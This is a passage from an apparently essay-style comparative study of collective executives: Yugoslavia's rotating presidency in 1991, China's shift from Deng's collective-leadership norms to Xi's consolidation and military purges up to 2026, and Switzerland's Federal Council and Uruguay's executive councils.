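The chair was due to pass from Jović to Mesić on 15 May. All eight members met, and the members for Serbia, Vojvodina and Kosovo voted against Mesić while Montenegro's abstained, according to the Los Angeles Times. That left him with at most four of the five votes he needed, so the abstention had the same effect as a vote against him. A second attempt later that week also failed.

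Jović's term was over and nobody could replace him, so the country had no head of state and the army had no lawful commander. Marković's government tried to fill the gap, but the republics mostly ignored it.

Mesić finally became chairman at the end of June, after ministers from the European Community had pressed Serbia's side to accept him. By then Slovenia and Croatia had declared independence and the army was fighting in Slovenia. The presidency could still reach decisions that suited Serbia. On 18 July it agreed to withdraw the army from Slovenia, where few Serbs lived. But when Mesić ordered the troops in Croatia back to their barracks in September, Kadijević refused, even though the chairman was supposed to command the army.

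### The four-member remnant

By August the important discussions were taking place outside the presidency. Jović's diary refers to "the six men", meaning himself, Milošević, Branko Kostić, President Momir Bulatović of Montenegro, Kadijević and his chief of staff, General Blagoje Adžić. Only Jović and Kostić were members of the presidency. On 14 August the six agreed to consult each other systematically. Milošević had no constitutional authority over the army, but Kadijević accepted his authority anyway, according to the commentary in Peščanik's *The break up of Yugoslavia part II*. Business had similarly moved from the Politburo to Stalin's office in the 1930s, but Milošević's generals were allies who commanded their own force and could still refuse him.

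On 1 October 1991 Branko Kostić, now vice-chairman, signed an act, later examined by the ICTY, declaring an imminent threat of war. The constitution allowed the presidency to issue decrees with the force of law during such a threat. The members for Serbia, Montenegro, Vojvodina and Kosovo then began to meet without the other four and claimed to act as the presidency. *The Chronology of Disintegration*, an article in the Belgrade magazine *Vreme*, ridiculed their claim that this was constitutional. Even by the practice of March, when Drnovšek had to attend to bring the number present to five, they were one member short.

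The four could now issue orders as well as block them, but few people outside Serbia, Montenegro and the army took notice. Mesić gave up the chair in December. Serbia and Montenegro formed a smaller federation in April 1992, and the old presidency was gone by mid-June.

### Was the presidency already failing?

Many scholars trace the collapse to the 1974 constitution. Šturanović's study of the federal system it created, *Federalizam po Ustavu SFRJ iz 1974. godine* (2024), argues that the constitution's consensus requirements gave every republic and province a veto and so blocked decision-making. It also cites the lack of political pluralism as a cause. The League of Communists, which had helped hold the system together, fell apart in January 1990. In March 1991 Bućin told his colleagues that they had been unable to agree even on much less serious matters.

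The presidency was less paralysed than this suggests. It could decide by majority, and did so on the 1990 amnesty, against Serbia's wishes. During the March sessions Drnovšek pointed out that the presidency had adopted many of the army's earlier proposals. He thought relations between the republics had broken down long before he and his colleagues took office. By then the main difficulty was getting anyone to obey the presidency's decisions. In January 1991, for example, it ordered illegal armed units to give up their weapons, and Croatia did not comply.

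Milošević's responsibility is also hard to separate from these older weaknesses, because he made some of them worse. Marković, whose reforms had ended hyperinflation, testified in 2003 that Milošević had essentially destroyed his programme, according to IWPR's trial report *Ante Marković prekinuo dvanaestogodišnje ćutanje* (2003). Milošević's takeover of Kosovo and Vojvodina also gave Slovenes and Croats good reason to fear what Serbia would do with a stronger federation. Much of the evidence comes from people defending their own conduct. Tromp, who has studied the tribunal's records on Milošević, notes that some historians consider the memoirs and witness accounts contradictory and "hardly impartial".

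The capture of votes seems to explain why the presidency failed when it did. If Kosovo, Vojvodina and Montenegro had still chosen their members freely, Mesić would probably have taken the chair on time in May, and the four-member remnant could not have existed. It is much less likely that this would have saved Yugoslavia, since Slovenia was already leaving and the generals ignored Mesić even after he became chairman. A working presidency might have helped the republics negotiate their separation, perhaps with less bloodshed, but only if the army had been willing to obey it.

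## China: from Deng's rules to Xi's command, 1980–2026

In August 1980, three months after Tito died, Deng Xiaoping told an enlarged meeting of the Chinese Politburo that individual leaders had gained too much power. Over the next three decades the Chinese Communist Party adopted terms of office, retirement ages and a regular way of preparing successors. Xi Jinping, its leader since November 2012, has abolished or bypassed nearly all of these limits for top leaders. By November 2026 the commission that commands the army had shrunk from seven members to two, Xi and one general.

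The party's structure resembles the Soviet one. A congress meets every five years and elects the Central Committee. The Central Committee formally elects the Politburo, which has about 25 members, and its Standing Committee, whose five to nine members have usually settled the most important questions. A general secretary leads the party. The army answers to the party's Central Military Commission (CMC), which has its own chairman. (A state commission of the same name normally has the same members.) The state presidency is largely ceremonial.

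### Deng's case against one-man rule

Deng gave his speech *On the Reform of the System of Party and State Leadership* (Deng, 1980) four years after Mao Zedong's death, while Mao's chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, was losing his posts. He complained that party committees had taken over all decisions in the name of centralised leadership, and that a few secretaries then decided everything for the committees, whose members rarely voted on major questions. He said Mao had respected collective leadership from 1935 until the mid-1950s, but nobody had turned this habit into firm rules, and it broke down after 1958.

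Deng therefore blamed institutions more than character. He argued that good institutions can restrain bad leaders, while bad ones can push even good leaders to do harm. He recalled Mao saying that Stalin's abuses could not have happened in Britain, France or the United States. Deng added that Mao had understood this but had not fixed the problem in his own party.

Deng wanted leaders to hold fewer posts at once and the party to stop doing the government's work. "No leading cadre should hold any office indefinitely," he said ("cadre" is the party's word for an official). He also wanted veterans to choose and promote younger successors within their own lifetimes. That April the Politburo had barred veterans who could no longer work from standing for the Central Committee, according to *Abolition of the lifetime tenure system for leading cadres*.

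The argument was convenient for Deng, because its objection to combining posts forced Hua to give up the premiership. It did not solve the old problem of enforcement. Deng called for organisations to supervise officials impartially, but he assumed that the party would lead the whole system, so nobody outside the party could make its leader follow the rules.

### Which limits were law and which were custom

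The party wrote down some of the limits that followed, but these applied mainly to state offices and to officials below the Politburo.

| Limit | Written rule | Custom |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of office | The 1982 state constitution allowed the president and the premier two consecutive five-year terms. | Leaders came to expect the general secretary to leave after two terms as well. No rule limited his terms or the CMC chairman's. |
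| Retirement | A 1982 party decision set retirement at 65 for ministers and provincial leaders, and at 60 for their deputies. | From 2002, Politburo members aged 68 or over stepped down at the next congress. |
| Division of work | The party constitution called for collective leadership combined with individual responsibility. | Each Standing Committee member ran a field, such as the economy, propaganda or the police. |
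| Succession | None. | The future leader joined the Standing Committee five or ten years early. |

The presidency was the weakest of the three top offices, so its term limit did little by itself. The limit became more important in 1993, when Jiang Zemin, already general secretary and CMC chairman, also became president. This went against Deng's advice about combining posts, but it linked two offices that had no term limit to one that did. The link was loose, since Jiang gave up the party leadership in 2002 and the presidency in 2003 but remained CMC chairman until 2004.

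Leaders first used the age limits against rivals. In 1997 a limit of 70 forced out Qiao Shi, Jiang's main competitor, although Jiang was 71. Lowering the limit to 68 in 2002 ended the career of Li Ruihuan, who had just turned 68 and was not an ally of Jiang's. Politburo members then retired according to this limit in 2007 and 2012. But no published rule set it, and in 2016 a party official dismissed it as a popular saying.

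### Deng above his own rules

The CIA's *China*, an assessment of Deng's political system written while he ran it, describes how heavily he relied on new party and state constitutions to make collective leadership last. His own power did not depend on either document. He was never general secretary, premier or president, and his only top post was chairman of the Central Military Commission, which he held from 1981 to 1989.

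In January 1987 a group of party elders and senior officials, some of whom had no seat on the Politburo, pressed General Secretary Hu Yaobang into resigning. Under the party constitution only the Central Committee could choose a general secretary, but it merely confirmed the change months later. Deng left the Standing Committee at the party congress that autumn. The congress amended the party constitution so that he could stay on as chairman of the Central Military Commission, and the new Central Committee secretly agreed to refer the most important questions to him. The public learned of the agreement in May 1989, when Hu's successor, Zhao Ziyang, told the visiting Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev about it.

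The next day the Standing Committee met at Deng's house to discuss the student protests in Tiananmen Square. Its members disagreed about martial law, and Deng decided to impose it. Zhao lost his post, and Deng and the other elders chose Jiang to replace him. In 1992, when he no longer held any office, Deng toured southern China and pushed Jiang into resuming market reforms. That year he also had the 49-year-old Hu Jintao put on the Standing Committee, which settled who would follow Jiang ten years later.

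Deng's informal authority therefore both undermined and upheld the rules. Two general secretaries fell because he had lost confidence in them. But while he was alive, he could also have dismissed Jiang, and most collective leaderships lack such an enforcer. Country Studies' *The Politics of Modernization* questioned whether China's leaders could agree without a figure of Deng's stature. Deng died in 1997, and the handover he had arranged went ahead in 2002. Since then, no one as powerful has chosen a party leader's successor.

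### Xi's first term, 2012–2017

Under Hu Jintao, from 2002 to 2012, the nine members of the Standing Committee mostly left one another's portfolios alone. This protected them from one another but also let them build personal power bases. The best known belonged to Zhou Yongkang, who oversaw the police and had a large following in the oil industry. In 2012 Bo Xilai, a Politburo member openly campaigning for promotion, fell from power after his wife murdered a British businessman. Many senior officials seem to have concluded that the party needed a stronger leader, which may be why Xi's early steps met so little resistance.

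Xi became general secretary and CMC chairman on the same day in November 2012, because Hu gave up both posts together. The Standing Committee shrank to seven members, and the official in charge of the police no longer had a seat on it.

**The anti-corruption campaign** came first. In 2014 the party expelled Zhou Yongkang, a retired Standing Committee member, and the following year a court sentenced him to life in prison. Until then, an unwritten understanding had protected serving and retired Standing Committee members from prosecution. Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong, the two generals who had largely run the army under Hu, were purged in 2014 and 2015. In 2017 the party removed Sun Zhengcai, one of the two Politburo members young enough to be obvious candidates to succeed Xi.

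By October 2026 the authorities had punished 7.922 million people since Xi took office, including 963 officials whose posts the central leadership controls, according to 聯合新聞網's *中共從嚴治黨《決定》全文公布*. The campaign reached far beyond Xi's rivals. But corruption was so common that investigators could find a real case against many senior people, so whoever decided which cases to open had power over all of them.

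**New commissions** moved decisions away from Xi's colleagues. In late 2013 and early 2014 the party set up central bodies for reform, national security and internet policy, and Xi chaired all three. He also led the group that set economic policy, where the premier, Li Keqiang, would normally have expected the main role. Nobody lost a seat through these changes, but a Standing Committee member who disliked a policy might now first see it after one of Xi's commissions had settled it. In 2018 the party made several of these groups permanent.

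**The military reorganisation** began at the end of 2015. Xi broke up the four general departments that had run the army's staff work, political work, logistics and weapons. The department chiefs had been powerful enough to filter what the chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC) heard. Xi divided the departments' work among fifteen smaller offices directly under the CMC and replaced the seven military regions with five theatre commands.

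Xi also insisted on the "chairman responsibility system", under which the chairman has the final say on military questions and the other CMC members advise him. The 1982 state constitution had already given the chairman overall responsibility, but Hu had left most business to his vice-chairmen. The written law had thus favoured one-man command, but custom had softened it. The party added the system to its own constitution in 2017.

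**The title of "core"** followed in October 2016, when the Central Committee began to refer to the leadership "with Comrade Xi Jinping as the core". Deng had introduced the term in 1989 to strengthen Jiang, and Hu never received it. The title gives its holder no defined powers, but it made opposing Xi much harder to distinguish from opposing the party. A year later the Politburo decided that its members would submit annual written reports on their work to the party centre and to Xi, which moved them some way towards being his subordinates rather than his colleagues.

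### No successor and no last day, 2017–2022

By custom, the congress of October 2017 should have put Xi's successor on the Standing Committee, but it promoted nobody young enough to serve two full terms after him. It also wrote Xi's name into the party constitution as the author of a guiding "Thought", an honour that only Mao had received while in office.

In March 2018 the legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions. State media said the three top posts should have matching rules. Without the change, Xi could still have lawfully stayed on as general secretary and CMC chairman, the posts that carried power, but someone else would have become president in 2023. Even a weak president would have had a public title, foreign visitors and a claim to be next in line. Abolishing the limit also signaled to officials well in advance that Xi did not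 intend to leave, so they had little reason to look for a new patron.

Xi began a third term as general secretary in October 2022. Li Keqiang and Wang Yang, both 67, left the Standing Committee although custom would have let them stay. Hu Chunhua, the other possible successor from Sun's generation, lost even his Politburo seat, while General Zhang Youxia kept his at 72. Three of the four newcomers to the Standing Committee had previously worked directly for Xi. One of them, Li Qiang, had been his chief of staff in Zhejiang province and became premier the following March without having been a vice-premier.

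Collective leadership had ended by then, if not before. The end is hard to date exactly because Xi has never dismissed a sitting member of the Standing Committee between congresses. He waited for their terms to end and then decided who came back. In 2012 he had probably not been able to choose most of his colleagues, but by 2022 he could drop a serving premier with no visible objection.

### The military purge, 2023–2026

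The Central Committee elected in 2022 chose a CMC of seven, consisting of Xi and six officers. Five of the six have since fallen, and The Free Press Journal's *Xi Jinping Cleanses High Command* lists them:

- Li Shangfu lost his post as defence minister in October 2023 and his party membership in June 2024.
- Miao Hua headed the Political Work Department, which handles senior appointments. The party suspended him in November 2024 and expelled him in October 2025.
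- He Weidong, a vice-chairman, disappeared from public view in March 2025. The party expelled him together with Miao.
- Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department, came under investigation in January 2026.

The legislature's standing committee removed Zhang and Liu from the state commission on 28 August (CNA, *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission*, 2026). On 21 September the Politburo approved their expulsion from the party. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), the official announcement, accuses them of forming cliques, being disloyal to the party and taking very large bribes from people they helped promote. Their cases then went to military prosecutors. The Politburo acted on reports from the CMC, whose only active members by then were Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who had run military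 discipline for years.

The Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October and confirmed 33 expulsions, according to a Reuters report carried in The Standard's *China's Communist Party confirms expulsion of 33 officials*. Those expelled included Zhang, Liu and Ma Xingrui, a Politburo member and former party secretary of Xinjiang. No plenum since 1978 had confirmed so many expulsions, according to HK01's *五中全會｜開除33名高層黨籍 含馬興瑞張又俠 改革開放後最多*. The previous year's plenum had confirmed 14.

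Not all of the 33 were soldiers. The meeting dealt with 34 cases, one of which ended in a lesser penalty, and 16 of the 34 involved military officers. Another eight involved managers of state arms companies, according to HeadTopics' Japanese commentary *中共軍トップ5人が粛清、指導体制麻痺で空席が相次ぐ*.

Attendance had also fallen. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) reports that 162 full members and 117 alternates attended, or 279 of the 376 people elected in 2022. Absence alone doesn't mean the other 97 were in trouble, as ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026) notes. But the purge extends well beyond the Central Committee's list. A *South China Morning Post* report, relayed in UA.News' *Likely new PLA theatre chiefs spotted at China's plenum*, counts about 30 generals under investigation since 2023 and nine more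 who have disappeared from view.

Xi did not fill the empty CMC seats. Even Dong Jun, the defence minister for almost three years, has not joined the commission. Deputies are running the Joint Staff Department and the Political Work Department, and nobody has formally replaced Miao in two years. In August CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts.

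The plenum did promote Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo. This was the first such appointment between congresses in three decades, according to a *Japan Times* report cited by UA.News in *Zhang Shengmin joins Chinese Communist Party Politburo*. Zhang served in an artillery unit early on but made his career in political work and discipline, so the commission that commands the army now has no one with a background in running operations.

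### Why Xi's own appointees fell

Most of the generals who have fallen since 2023 owed their posts to Xi, whereas those who fell in 2014 and 2015 were holdovers from earlier leaders. Reuters describes Zhang Youxia as long seen as Xi's closest military ally (*China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption*, The Straits Times). Their families had known each other since the revolution, and Xi had kept Zhang on past the usual retirement age. The 33 also included Zhong Shaojun, who had been Xi's secretary in Zhejiang in the 2000s and later ran the CMC's general office for him.

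Part of the explanation is probably that many of the charges are true. Officers had bought and sold promotions for decades, and weapons budgets were large and secret. The fall of so many arms-company managers is consistent with corruption in procurement. Xi also wants the army to be more capable by its centenary in August 2027, and bad equipment or incompetent commanders would seriously hinder that. But corruption does not explain the timing very well. Zhang ran weapons procurement from 2012 to 2017, and if he took bribes then, Xi had many years to find out.

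The official charge of forming cliques points to a problem with appointing loyalists. A leader who picks loyal generals must let them pick colonels, and after a few years the colonels are loyal to the generals. Miao's department handled promotions, so he was especially well placed to build a following. Once the leader's former rivals are gone, the people best able to organise against him are those he promoted. Brezhnev owed his rise to Khrushchev and helped to remove him in 1964. Xi has often spoken about the Soviet collapse and surely knows that history.

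Zhang had seniority, combat experience from the 1979 war with Vietnam and a following of his own, so this account fits him well. After the investigation into him became public, the army's newspaper accused him and Liu of trampling on the chairman responsibility system. That suggests Xi believed Zhang was making decisions that Xi considered his own, though it doesn't show that Zhang was planning to act against him. The account is less convincing for Zhong, a former civilian aide with no troops or famous relatives. He may have exploited his control of access to Xi, or he may have fallen because people he had recommended fell.

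Alternatively, the generals may have caused one another's downfall. Miao and He had both served for years in units based in Fujian, where Xi also worked, while Zhang's connections lay elsewhere. Some analysts think that Zhang's side supplied the evidence against Miao and He, and that their removal left Zhang too strong for Xi's comfort. This fits the order of events, but no public evidence confirms it. The party has released only accusations and tries such cases behind closed doors.

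### Was collective rule ever institutionalised?

In "Authoritarian Resilience" (2003), Andrew Nathan argued that the party had solved much of its succession problem. Jiang had retired roughly on schedule, and Hu, the designated successor, had taken over without a purge or an intervention by the army. Nathan thought norms bound Chinese leaders more than they had bound Mao or Deng.

Susan Shirk explained why such norms might hold. Top leaders appointed the officials who filled much of the Central Committee, and the Central Committee elected the top leaders, so each had a reason to keep the other content. In "The Return to Personalistic Rule" (2018), she described collective leadership as a system that Deng had built and Xi was dismantling.

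The Vivekananda International Foundation, an Indian think tank, also considers Deng's 1980 speech fundamental to how the party worked under his successors. Cheng Li explained collective leadership more by a balance between two coalitions. Officials who had risen through the Communist Youth League, such as Hu Jintao, shared the top posts with a group led by children of revolutionary leaders, such as Xi. In 2016 Li still doubted that Xi had ended collective leadership. By 2022 the Youth League's leading figures had lost their places at the top.

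Joseph Fewsmith argued in *Rethinking Chinese Politics* (2021) that the supposed rules never constrained anyone who had the power to break them. Jiang used the age limit against Qiao Shi and ignored it himself. He packed the Standing Committee with allies before he left, which weakened Hu for years. On this view, Hu's leadership was collective because Hu was weak, and Xi did what any leader in his position would have tried.

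Joseph Torigian, in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022), found that Deng's victory depended more on personal prestige, damaging material about rivals and influence over the army and police than on votes or policy. CISAC's *China's leadership power increasingly concentrated* similarly cites research by Warren Sun and Frederick Teiwes, who found no real difference between Hua and Deng on economic reform and concluded that Deng had used false charges to displace Hua. It also quotes the party veteran Li Rui, who called Deng "half a Mao Zedong".

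The two sides are partly measuring different things. The retirements of 2002, 2007 and 2012 followed a pattern, and officials planned their careers around it. The pattern was useful because people who expect to retire safely have less reason to plot. But an institution in the stronger sense has to bind a leader who would rather ignore it, and the sceptics have the better case that the retirement rules did not. Before Xi, only Deng and, to a lesser degree, Jiang were strong enough to break the rules at will, and both broke them.

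Still, Xi acted as though the rules mattered to some degree. He took ten years, and he amended the constitution when he could have had a loyal ally hold the presidency for him. The norms probably made it somewhat harder for him to stay in power. They could not do more without people prepared to defend them, and the anti-corruption campaign had given potential defenders good reason to keep quiet.

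### Do the purges show strength or insecurity?

Xi removed Zhang, the most powerful officer in the country, without any visible resistance from the army or the party. According to the communiqué, the Central Committee "fully affirmed" the Politburo's work. The committee's resolution, published by Xinhua as *中共中央关于持之以恒推进全面从严治党若干重大问题的决定* (2026), describes the establishment of Xi's core position as decisive for the country's rejuvenation. UA.News quotes Neil Thomas of the Asia Society, who thinks Xi puts political loyalty first in the army but also cares about its readiness to fight.

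Others see a leader who trusts nobody. The commentary on HeadTopics notes that Mao and Deng also purged powerful generals but quickly replaced them. Xi has left the seats empty, and according to the same commentary he had not inspected any military units in 2026. Chen Pokong, an analyst in the United States, thinks the vacancies are a sign of insecurity and unresolved struggles at the top. Su Tzu-yun, of a defence research institute in Taiwan, thinks they could tighten Xi's control of the army while weakening the commission. Both spoke to the *Epoch Times*, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government, and The Tribune's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens* reports their views.

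The October resolution has added to the argument, because it also praises collective leadership and condemns arbitrary decisions by individuals. Lianhe Zaobao's *中共要求"一把手"不得搞一言堂 不得层层要求维护个人权威* summarises the new rules for the heads of party committees. They must speak last in discussions, may not replace a group's decision with their own, and may not demand that subordinates uphold their personal authority. The discipline office alongside each committee must report at least every six months to the discipline office above it on how the committee's leaders, especially its head, use their power. The HeadTopics commentary raises the possibility that this is a concession to officials in return for letting Xi stay on indefinitely.

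That reading seems doubtful. The rules apply to party secretaries in provinces, ministries and companies, and stop them from concentrating power as Xi has. They leave his own position unchanged. A leader who wants no rival centres of loyalty has good reason to promote collective leadership below him. Xi also led the group that drafted the resolution, and an official quoted in Xinhua's *Xi plays decisive role in drafting CPC leadership's resolution* (2026) said Xi had personally planned it.

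Xi can also be both powerful and insecure. He can evidently remove anyone he likes, but he can't count on officials to carry out his orders. In a January speech published in October, he complained that officials were ignoring some directives or applying them wrongly, ABC Color reports. Purges may make this worse, because frightened subordinates hide problems and avoid decisions. Purges also leave Xi with fewer people he trusts each year, so he is less likely to learn of a conspiracy from one of them. None of this shows that a conspiracy exists.

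The next congress, due in the second half of 2027, may provide better evidence. Xi will then be 74, and Business Today's *China's Communist Party expels 33 senior officials* reports that observers widely expect him to seek a fourth term. He will need to appoint a new CMC, and the officers he chooses will know what happened to the last one. He has still not named a successor. Ambitious officials could shift their loyalty to that person, but if Xi dies or becomes too ill to govern before naming one, the party has no binding rule for deciding who replaces him.

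## Plural executives that lasted or were ended by vote

A council of seven has governed Switzerland since 1848, and no member has ever made himself ruler over the others. Uruguay tried a shared executive twice. The first attempt ended in a coup in 1933, and voters abolished the second in 1966. San Marino has had two heads of state at a time since the thirteenth century, though they have little power. Bosnia and Herzegovina has had a three-member presidency since 1996. Its members often cannot agree on important questions, but it has lasted, partly because foreign officials and troops keep watch over the country.

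### How the Swiss Federal Council works

The Federal Council is both Switzerland's government and its collective head of state. After each general election, the two chambers of parliament meet jointly to fill the seven seats one at a time. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council election*, they vote by secret ballot, and sitting councillors stand for re-election first, in order of seniority. A winner needs more than half of the valid votes. In the first two rounds, members of parliament can vote for any eligible citizen. After that, no new candidates can enter, and the candidate with the fewest votes drops out each round. Voting on one seat at a time probably protects sitting councillors, because a party that helps unseat a rival's councillor may lose its own in a later vote.

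Swiss councillors serve four-year terms and can stand again without limit. During a term, parliament cannot hold a vote of no confidence, and the government cannot dissolve parliament or call early elections, according to the website Swiss Spectator. France's Directory and its legislature also lacked these powers over each other, and their conflicts ended in a coup. The Swiss arrangement has been much calmer, perhaps because councillors stay in office even when parliament or a referendum rejects one of their bills.

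Each of the seven members of Switzerland's Federal Council runs a department, but the federal constitution (1999) requires the council to decide as a body. Every year parliament elects one of the seven as president. The president chairs the meetings and breaks ties, but otherwise has no more power than the other six, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Everything you need to know about the Swiss presidency*. Councillors usually look for a compromise before they vote. Once they have decided, all of them must defend the decision in public, even if they or their parties disagree with it.

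The balance between parties is only a custom. In 1959 the four largest parties agreed to split the seats two, two, two and one, a split the Swiss call the "magic formula". The constitution requires parliament to take care that the regions and languages are fairly represented but does not mention parties. Swissinfo's *This was more than just a Swiss Federal Council election* lists two more unwritten rules: parliament elects the candidates the parties put forward, and does not vote out sitting councillors.

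No councillor has his own army. The defence minister is one of the seven, and in wartime parliament elects a commander-in-chief. In August 1939 it chose Henri Guisan as general and gave the council sweeping emergency powers. Because all seven councillors shared these powers, it was harder for any one of them to use the war to gain power over the others. But the council was slow to give the powers up, and in 1949 voters had to pass an initiative to restore normal lawmaking.

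### Voting a councillor out

More than a hundred people have served on the Swiss Federal Council, and only four have stood for re-election and lost, according to the council's *Federal Council elections since 1848*. This count slightly understates parliament's influence, because parties and parliament have sometimes pushed councillors into resigning.

The first two to lose their seats were Ulrich Ochsenbein in 1854 and Jean-Jacques Challet-Venel in 1872. Both belonged to the Radicals, the liberal party that then dominated parliament. According to Swissinfo, the Radicals no longer trusted Ochsenbein, and Challet-Venel had opposed their plans for a new constitution. Both lost to challengers from their own party, so neither defeat changed the balance between parties.

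For the next 131 years, Parliament re-elected every sitting councillor who stood. In 2003 the Swiss People's Party (SVP), by then the largest party, wanted a second seat. Parliament gave it one by electing Christoph Blocher, the SVP's dominant politician, in place of the Christian Democrat Ruth Metzler. Hirter reports in *Bundesratswahlen 2003* (2003) that before that year's parliamentary election, voting out a sitting councillor had still seemed an unlikely breach of a taboo.

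Four years later parliament voted Blocher out. The Social Democrats and Greens had declared him unacceptable as a councillor, and leading Christian Democrats also opposed him. The SVP threatened to expel its other councillors from its parliamentary group if he lost, but its second councillor, Samuel Schmid, said he would stay in the government anyway (Hirter 2007, *Bundesratswahlen 2007*). Blocher's opponents voted for Eveline Widmer-Schlumpf, a member of his party who was not an official candidate. She led 116 votes to 111 in the first round and won with 125 in the second (Swissinfo, *Blocher ousted by Swiss parliament*).

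The SVP disowned Schmid and Widmer-Schlumpf and declared itself in opposition. The two joined a breakaway party. The SVP returned to the council about a year later, when parliament elected Ueli Maurer to replace Schmid. Widmer-Schlumpf stayed on the council until 2015. Blocher remained powerful in his party but never got his seat back.

Parliament could replace Blocher at a scheduled election, so his fellow councillors did not have to plot against him as Khrushchev's colleagues did in 1964. But there is no sign that any of the four defeated councillors was trying to take over the state, so their defeats do not show that parliament could stop someone who was. Jean-Marie Musy, a Christian Democrat with extreme-right connections, may have come closest to such an attempt. In 1934 he tried to persuade his colleagues to resign with him, apparently to bring about a political crisis. They refused,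 and he resigned alone.

Parliament can also show its displeasure without removing anyone. In late 2010 an oversight committee accused the foreign minister, Micheline Calmy-Rey, of exceeding her powers in a dispute with Libya. It was her turn to be president, and parliament elected her with only 106 votes, the worst result since 1919 according to Année Politique Suisse's *Wahlen des Bundespräsidiums*.

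### Uruguay divides the executive, 1919–33

José Batlle y Ordóñez, twice president of Uruguay, had observed Swiss politics while travelling in Europe. He feared that Uruguay's constitution would eventually let a president with bad intentions become a dictator. In 1913, during his second term, he proposed replacing the presidency with a council of nine.

Voters would have replaced seven of the nine members one at a time, one each year. Chasquetti explains in *Tres experimentos constitucionales* that the main opposition, the National Party, would have needed to win at least four elections in a row to gain a majority. The National Party's leaders concluded that Batlle wanted to keep his own Colorado Party in power for good. Many Colorados opposed him too. In July 1916 his opponents won the election for a constitutional convention, but six months later his supporters won control of parliament.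 The two sides then agreed on a compromise that satisfied neither.

The new constitution, which took effect in 1919, kept a president and added a nine-member National Council of Administration. The president handled foreign policy and public order, commanded the armed forces, and appointed the ministers of defence, the interior and foreign affairs. The council ran most other areas of government, including education, industry and public works, and decided ordinary business by majority vote. Its main influence over the police was that the president had to choose police chiefs from its shortlists of three.

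Voters elected councillors for six years. The winning party took two-thirds of the seats up for election and the runner-up took the rest. (Weinstein, in *Uruguay, Colegiado*, has two seats coming up every two years, but Chasquetti's figure of three must be right, since nine people could not otherwise serve six years each.)

The arrangement worked tolerably while the economy was doing well. The National Party never won the presidency in this period, but it had a say in policy and appointments, and after the 1924 election one of its members chaired the council. This was a considerable change from 1904, when the party had fought a civil war against the government. But decisions were slow. Former presidents and party leaders sat on the council and argued about national politics when they should have been dealing with routine business. Elections for the various offices fell in different years,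 so nearly every year between 1919 and 1933 had one.

The council's ability to govern also depended on the president. Presidents between 1922 and 1928 kept a low profile and left it room to act, but Gabriel Terra, who took office in 1931, did not. He had been elected as a follower of Batlle but broke with Batlle's faction, which held all six Colorado seats on the council after the 1932 election. The Depression had also hit Uruguay's exports, and Terra complained that he could not deal with the emergency while sharing power.

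A lawful change to the constitution needed two-thirds majorities in both chambers of two successive parliaments. Early in 1933 Terra instead proposed a referendum aimed at abolishing the council, but his opponents in parliament blocked it. He then used emergency security powers, and parliament voted to reject them. On 31 March he closed parliament and abolished the council in a self-coup, a seizure of unlawful powers by someone who already held executive office.

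Terra controlled the army and the ministry that ran the police, while the council had no force to resist him with. France's constitution of 1795 had at least barred the Directors from commanding troops. Terra also needed political allies, and found them in Luis Alberto de Herrera, who led most of the National Party, and in smaller Colorado factions. The constitution they wrote the following year gave each of the two winning factions half of the Senate.

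### The nine-member council, 1952–67

Batlle's followers returned to power in the 1940s and still wanted a council without a president. They got one in 1952, largely because it suited several politicians. Herrera had opposed the idea for decades, but after losing the elections of 1946 and 1950 he saw that a council would let his party share power without winning the presidency. Some Colorados wanted to prevent Batlle's popular nephew, Luis Batlle Berres, from becoming president again. Andrés Martínez Trueba, the newly elected president, began the talks that led to his own office being abolished. Voters narrowly approved the change in a December 1951 referendum with very low turnout.

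The new National Council of Government had nine members who served four-year terms, six from the winning party and three from the runner-up. The council decided by simple majority, appointed ministers, and could veto laws. No single president commanded the army any longer, and from 1955 the chair rotated yearly among the majority's members.

In 1958 the National Party won its first majority on a national executive in the twentieth century, and the Colorados handed over power. Policy changed less than many expected, partly because the Colorados kept three seats on the council and still helped run state companies. The government also needed an agreement with the International Monetary Fund, which limited its choices.

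The complaints grew as the economy stagnated and prices rose. The winning party held six of the nine seats, in theory an easy majority. But after 1958 two rival factions divided those six seats, three each at first and then four and two, so members had to bargain within the majority before they could govern. Chasquetti quotes the historian Benjamín Nahum, who thought the council acted too late or badly even when it agreed. Nahum found it especially unsuited to exchange rates, the budget and financial policy, which called for quick or confidential decisions. Parliament was also divided and kept summoning ministers for questioning.

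It is hard to tell how much of this was the council's fault. Weinstein blames Uruguay's political leadership and notes that authoritarian rule followed both experiments. Chasquetti thinks the economic crisis strongly influenced criticism of the council, but he still considers it slow and inefficient. His judgment seems fair, because the trouble with the two factions came from how the council worked and would have delayed decisions in a better economy too. Still, Switzerland has governed itself with councillors from four parties, so a mixed council need not be this slow.

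In 1958 and 1962, voters rejected proposals to return to a single president. Only about one in six supported the 1962 proposal. By 1966 most factions of both big parties wanted the change, and that November about 65 percent of voters backed their joint plan. On the same day, voters elected General Óscar Gestido president. He took office in March 1967, and the councillors left without resisting.

The new president had more power than the presidents of the 1940s. He could appoint and dismiss ministers, and he could send parliament urgent bills that became law if it did not act by a deadline. Only he could propose laws on pensions, public jobs and price controls. Gestido died that December, and his vice-president, Jorge Pacheco Areco, declared a state of emergency in June 1968, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *Uruguay (1911-present)*. Pacheco froze wages and prices that month,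 the kind of fast decision the council's critics had wanted, and he governed largely through emergency measures. In June 1973 his elected successor, Juan María Bordaberry, closed parliament with the army's backing, and the dictatorship that followed lasted until 1985.

The 1966 referendum did not necessarily cause the dictatorship. Inflation, strikes and an urban guerrilla movement that had formed in the early 1960s would have tested any government. Chasquetti also notes that Uruguay has kept the same basic form of executive since 1985, under presidents who have left office on time.

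### Six months in San Marino

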